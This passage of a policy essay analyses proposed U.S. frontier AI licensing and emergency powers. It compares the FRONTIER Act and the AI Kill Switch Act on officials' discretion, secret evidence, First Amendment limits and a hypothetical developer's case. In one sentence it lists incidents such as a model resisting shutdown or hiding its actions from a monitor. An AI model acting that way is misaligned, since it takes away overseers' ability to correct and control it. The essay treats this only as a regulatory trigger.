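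The charge of regulatory capture is also an argument about a company's motives, and a self-interested company can be right about a danger. Ball makes a related point against the investor Marc Andreessen, who blamed the government's crackdown on people who had warned about AI. Ball thinks the government acted because models had become dangerous, and acted clumsily because officials had ignored the warnings. Knowing whether Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic is useful, but officials would learn more by asking which of the plan's rules a capable newcomer could not meet.

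Sacks also overlooks how capture can happen without any regulation. A company that wants to influence a public rule has to make its case where competitors can reply. Under the 2026 arrangements, it needed only a seat at a private meeting or a phone call to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon's warning about Fable may have been justified, but a company with worse motives could have made the same call about a competitor, and the competitor would have had no right to hear what the caller said.

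## What rules could limit officials' discretion?

Rules cannot remove judgement from decisions about frontier AI, but they can limit it. They can make officials commit to a test before knowing which company it will hurt, and can make restrictions expire unless officials keep justifying them.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026 try to limit officials' discretion in emergencies. The House's FRONTIER Act, which would also license private checking bodies, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to shut down a model that customers are using. Neither bill would license developers, but a licensing law could borrow several of their safeguards and should avoid some of their gaps.

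### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

Published criteria prevent an official from inventing a test to fit a particular company. They also help newcomers, who would otherwise have to guess at requirements that incumbents learned in private meetings. But developers will design their models to meet the criteria, which will miss any danger that nobody thought to list. An authority could keep the power to stop a model for an unlisted reason, as long as it either publishes that reason as a new criterion within a couple of months or lifts the restriction.

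A rule could require officials to sign a statement of their reasons before any restriction takes effect, which would stop them from changing their justification later. The Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic came after two of the three actions it defended. American courts normally judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, so a signed statement would give a judge a fixed set of reasons to review. But writing one takes time, and attackers can learn from a detailed statement which weakness to look for.

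A deadline stops officials from refusing by doing nothing, but only if the law specifies what happens when they miss it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may then release its model, so a government could let models through by underfunding its testers. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company's petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, so officials could reject petitions by leaving them unread. For a new model, a better default would be one short extension, after which a court could order a named official to decide.

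Separating the assessor from the decider makes it harder for an official who wants a particular answer to shape the evidence, but it also means the decider knows less than the person who did the tests. The FRONTIER Act separates the roles only weakly. The Commerce Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that person and doesn't need their agreement. Publishing the Under Secretary's advice would at least force a Secretary who overruled it to explain why.

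Court review guards against unlawful decisions, but it is slow, and companies are reluctant to sue an official who will review their next model. A law could solve much of this by making the government go to court instead, for example by having a restriction lapse after 30 days unless a judge extends it. But judges would then have to weigh unfamiliar technical evidence in a hurry, sometimes in cases that nobody contests.

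Congress could also reserve the power to overturn a decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress can't do this just by a vote of one or both houses, so it would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto. That would make the power a poor check on decisions the president supports. It would also invite a company that had failed a safety test to lobby the legislators whose districts host its data centres. Making the officials' power expire every few years is a better way to involve Congress, because the president would then need Congress's agreement to renew it.

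Officials have less power over developers if restrictions expire quickly, but more if licences do, because they can punish an outspoken company by letting its licence run out. A licence that never expires, however, relies on officials to revoke it, which OSHA, the FAA and others were slow to do. Under American administrative law, if the holder of an expiring federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. As a compromise, an AI law could adopt this rule and require the developer to prove again, at each renewal, that it meets the criteria.

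Graduated penalties give officials a milder option when they think a penalty is too severe to use. The FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would fine a large developer only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for failing to register. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years might well choose to pay that rather than register. A longer list of penalties also gives officials more room to go easy on their friends, so the authority should publish in advance the usual penalty for each kind of breach.

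### Evidence that officials can't publish

Suppose a government laboratory finds that a model can break into the control systems of power stations. Publishing the evidence might show attackers how to do it. But if officials keep the evidence secret, the developer can't point out a mistake in the test, and the public can't tell a real danger from a pretext.

Some of this secrecy is avoidable. An authority can publish what it tests for and the score at which it will act, and keep only the test questions secret. It can also limit how long it keeps its evidence secret. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an authority could similarly release its evidence once the developer has fixed the model.

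Other evidence, such as a report from a spy inside a foreign hacking group, has to stay secret for longer. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the use of secret evidence in 2014. Two years earlier, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. That is a low minimum, since the government's decision may rest on the classified evidence.

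Britain goes somewhat further in certain security cases. A lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person who can't see it. After seeing the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss the case with that person. In an AI case, the advocate would also need an engineer with a clearance, because the dispute would often be about whether the test was sound.

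Rules could require a second laboratory to repeat the government's test. For example, the test might wrongly flag 10% of safe models and catch 90% of dangerous ones. If officials needed positive results from two laboratories whose errors were independent, they would flag only 1% of safe models, but they would also catch only 81% of dangerous ones. It therefore makes sense to let officials act on one positive result for a few weeks and require a second before they continue.

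The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer, at a hearing, "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order". The bill lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, but it makes no exception for classified evidence at the hearing. Read literally, this would force the Secretary to choose between exposing a source and dropping the evidence. The Kill Switch bill has the opposite problem, since it doesn't require the government to show the company any evidence.

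Showing the evidence to a developer's own cleared staff would be a reasonable compromise, but it would favour established companies. Anthropic got its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, could not wait that long to contest an order, so the authority should keep a pool of cleared engineers whom any developer can call on.

### A developer too important to shut down

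Revoking a licence harms everyone who relies on the developer. If hospitals, banks and the army all use its models, officials may decide that enforcing the law would do too much damage, and the developer will probably realise this.

In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of five giant accounting firms, of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. That same year KPMG, one of the four remaining firms, admitted its part in fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. They had good reason to worry about leaving only three firms. An AI authority that began with five licensees and revoked one license would have the same reason to worry about revoking a second.

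Licensing adds to the problem by limiting how many other developers customers can switch to. If five developers have equal shares of the market and one closes, each of the others needs 25% more capacity to take on its customers. With ten developers the figure is 11%, and with two it is 100%. The authority could require licensees to keep spare capacity, but idle chips are expensive, and a developer could use them for an undeclared training run.

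The most useful remedy is to separate permission to build from permission to release. An authority could then forbid a developer to train its next model while customers, including hospitals, keep using the current one. The penalty would still be severe because the developer would immediately start falling behind its rivals. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since an order can cover development alone, but the actions listed in the Kill Switch bill all concern models in use.

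If a model already in use is dangerous, freezing training doesn't help, and customers need a fallback. The Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary consider whether to require that companies can move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A licensing law should make a working fallback a condition of the licence. The authority should also make developers rehearse moving customers to it, which would reveal dependencies that nobody had written down.

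If the managers are the problem, the authority could replace them and keep the company running. Bank regulators can remove managers and take over a failing bank. To do the same at a frontier developer, the authority would need a temporary administrator who understood the work, and almost everyone who does is employed by a competitor.

The government has a conflict of interest when it buys AI models from developers it also regulates. Officials have a reason to overlook a developer's breaches if they depend on its model, and to find breaches if they are in a dispute with it. Agencies that buy from a developer should therefore have no say in whether it keeps its licence.

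### When a licence restrains speech

In American law, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts are more hostile to it than to punishing speech afterwards. An AI licence only partly resembles a prior restraint. Training a model is mostly an industrial activity, but it depends on code that people write, and the resulting model produces text.

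Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated such programs as weapons and required a licence to export them. Snuffle's author argued that this prevented him from teaching and publishing his work, and a federal district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program meant for machines to run rather than for people to read. Weights seem closer to object code, since nobody can read a model's billions of numbers. However, *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, so the question remains open.

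The speech claim is probably stronger against a licence to release a model than against a licence to train one. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that people create with a model's help, so cutting off access to a model affects its users' speech too. Stopping a training run doesn't take away a model that people already use to write.

Even if courts apply the First Amendment, Mark and Scher expect them to accept licensing as an "administrative prior restraint", which is lawful if the procedure is fair enough. They think a law making AI research secret would be a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume these unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research into algorithms would therefore be much harder to defend in an American court than its cap on training compute.

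The Supreme Court set out the procedure for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor, not the cinema, must go to court and prove its case. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the ruling must be prompt. In 1988 the court struck down a city law on newspaper racks because it gave the mayor almost unlimited freedom to refuse permits, and the newspaper didn't have to prove that the mayor had censored anyone.

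Courts require fewer procedural safeguards when a permit does not depend on content. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit rules for large events in parks, which had clear standards and access to the courts but not the full *Freedman* procedure. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen seems to fall between film censorship and a park permit, because it examines what the model writes but not anyone's opinions. Lawmakers would be safest using the full *Freedman* procedure for any restriction on release.

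Mark and Scher also argue that a licensing regime needs a new law, because courts no longer let agencies claim powers of major economic and political importance under old statutes. LawAI objects on similar grounds to the government using poorly suited powers without due process for the affected company, and wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible. But Mark and Scher worry that even under a new law, the ordinary rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

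They think due process poses little legal risk to licensing, provided the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Fixed criteria also strengthen an applicant's case for a hearing. Applicants usually have no constitutional right to a hearing about a licence that officials are free to refuse, but those who have met every condition in the law have a much better claim.

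### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What an order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Mainly the running of a model and customers' access to it |
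| Required finding | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has happened |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time with no limit on renewals | No expiry date |
| Appeal to the Secretary | Apply within 10 days; decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days, and silence means refusal |
| Appeal to a court | District court in Washington, once the order is final | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
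| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk but defines that term fairly loosely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the disaster itself is years away. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model which might help someone build a weapon in three years poses a foreseeable risk today.

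The Secretary must attach a technical assessment to the finding only if Commerce has already published methods for making one. The Secretary would therefore have more discretion if Commerce published nothing. The bill should require Commerce to publish the methods, and suspend the power to issue final orders until it does.

The biggest gap is the provisional order, which can last 45 days. The Secretary can issue one on a preliminary determination and doesn't have to publish it. The Secretary must normally give the developer a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both by deciding that the danger is too urgent. Before a final order, courts may block a provisional order only on a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary was punishing it for its public statements. The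 18 days of restrictions on Anthropic in June could have been imposed through a provisional order, with no judge and no published reasons. *Freedman* would allow a brief restraint, but 45 days followed by a lawsuit that the developer has to bring is hard to reconcile with it.

Some of the bill's other limits are stronger. Congress must receive a copy of any order within three days. If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary doesn't decide in time, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue a similar one unless the facts are materially different. Under the Kill Switch bill, by contrast, an order stays in force while officials delay.

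The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some improvised measures, but officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The export letter of June 2026 could have cited foreign spies, and the Pentagon cited the reliability of its suppliers. The clause also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, so the clause would neither give the Secretary power over them nor protect them from other officials.

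The Kill Switch bill requires an incident to have already occurred, which makes it harder for officials to abuse on the basis of a forecast. Covered incidents include a model that resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. But they also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Ordinary misbehaviour by an AI agent could meet that definition. The main protection against abuse would then be the requirement that any action be proportionate.

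The bill might also miss the newest models. It covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a model released this spring earned nothing last year. The Secretary could fix this by rule, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but that leaves a lot of power to the official the bill is meant to limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model. That attack, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, might therefore not have counted as an incident.

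Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticizes kill-switch proposals for leaving it unclear who may act, what they may shut off and when. The two bills specify who may act, but their provisions on when are much weaker.

The bills can also be tested against two concerns raised by critics of the 2026 decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that officials were blocking releases on unspecified criteria. Both bills would improve on that, because each specifies a finding officials must make and defines which models it covers. The Center for American Progress worried that officials might give one political party's committee access to a model and not the other's. The FRONTIER Act does not rule this out, since an order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". A final order that favored one party would be public, and a court could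 strike it down as arbitrary, but a provisional order might give that party an advantage before an election and then lapse.

Neither bill is law. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models. By mid-August, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, published an outline of a revision that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no text had followed. The Kill Switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early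 January, when unfinished bills expire. Lieu will then join the leadership of a Democratic House, so the idea has a fair chance of returning.

### Larkfield under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It does so by filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and paying a fee. The Act has no application to build a model, and this registration is the closest thing to one.

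Suppose the Act has been in force for two years, and Larkfield has earned $80 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI in the past three years. It starts its training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations on 12,000 chips, which will take about nine months. Starting the run makes it a large frontier developer, and it then has 90 days to register. Larkfield can therefore register when a third of the training is over, and the Under Secretary has no power to refuse the registration.

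In the eighth month, Larkfield sends Commerce the summary of risks from internal use that large developers must submit every three months. In it, Larkfield discloses that a partly trained copy of its model gives amateurs real help with dangerous pathogens. The Secretary orders Larkfield to stop training and using the model.

| Step | What the bill fixes | What an official still chooses |
|---|---|---|
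| Registration | The contents; no power to refuse | The form, and a fee that covers the cost of running the register |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | Larkfield must publish the framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor | The minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary sets by regulation |
| Opening a case | Nothing | Whether to act, and against which developer |
| Warning | Larkfield gets notice and a chance to fix the problem | Whether the danger is too urgent for a warning |
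| Provisional order, day 0 | A limit of 45 days | Whether the risk is "imminent"; what to stop and for whom; what Larkfield must do to end the order |
| Hearing, by day 40 | The Secretary must show the evidence and bears the burden of proof | Who holds the hearing; whether the evidence is "adequate" |
| Final order, by day 45 | A written finding, publication and a limit of 90 days | Whether to issue it, what to redact and whether to renew it |
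| Request to lift the order | An answer within 14 days; the Secretary must lift it if Larkfield has met the stated criteria | Whether Larkfield has met them |

Larkfield removes the dangerous biology from its training data, retrains part of the model and asks the Secretary to lift the order. It has to ask because the order normally also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained on its outputs. The Secretary decides the new version still falls short and issues a final order on day 45.

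Larkfield can now sue. The court must set a timetable within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Meanwhile, Larkfield has been paying for chips it can't use for this run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 45 days would cost about $26 million, nearly a third of what it earned in three years. A company with $10 billion in revenue could wait out a mistaken order, but Larkfield might have to accept whatever terms the Secretary offered.
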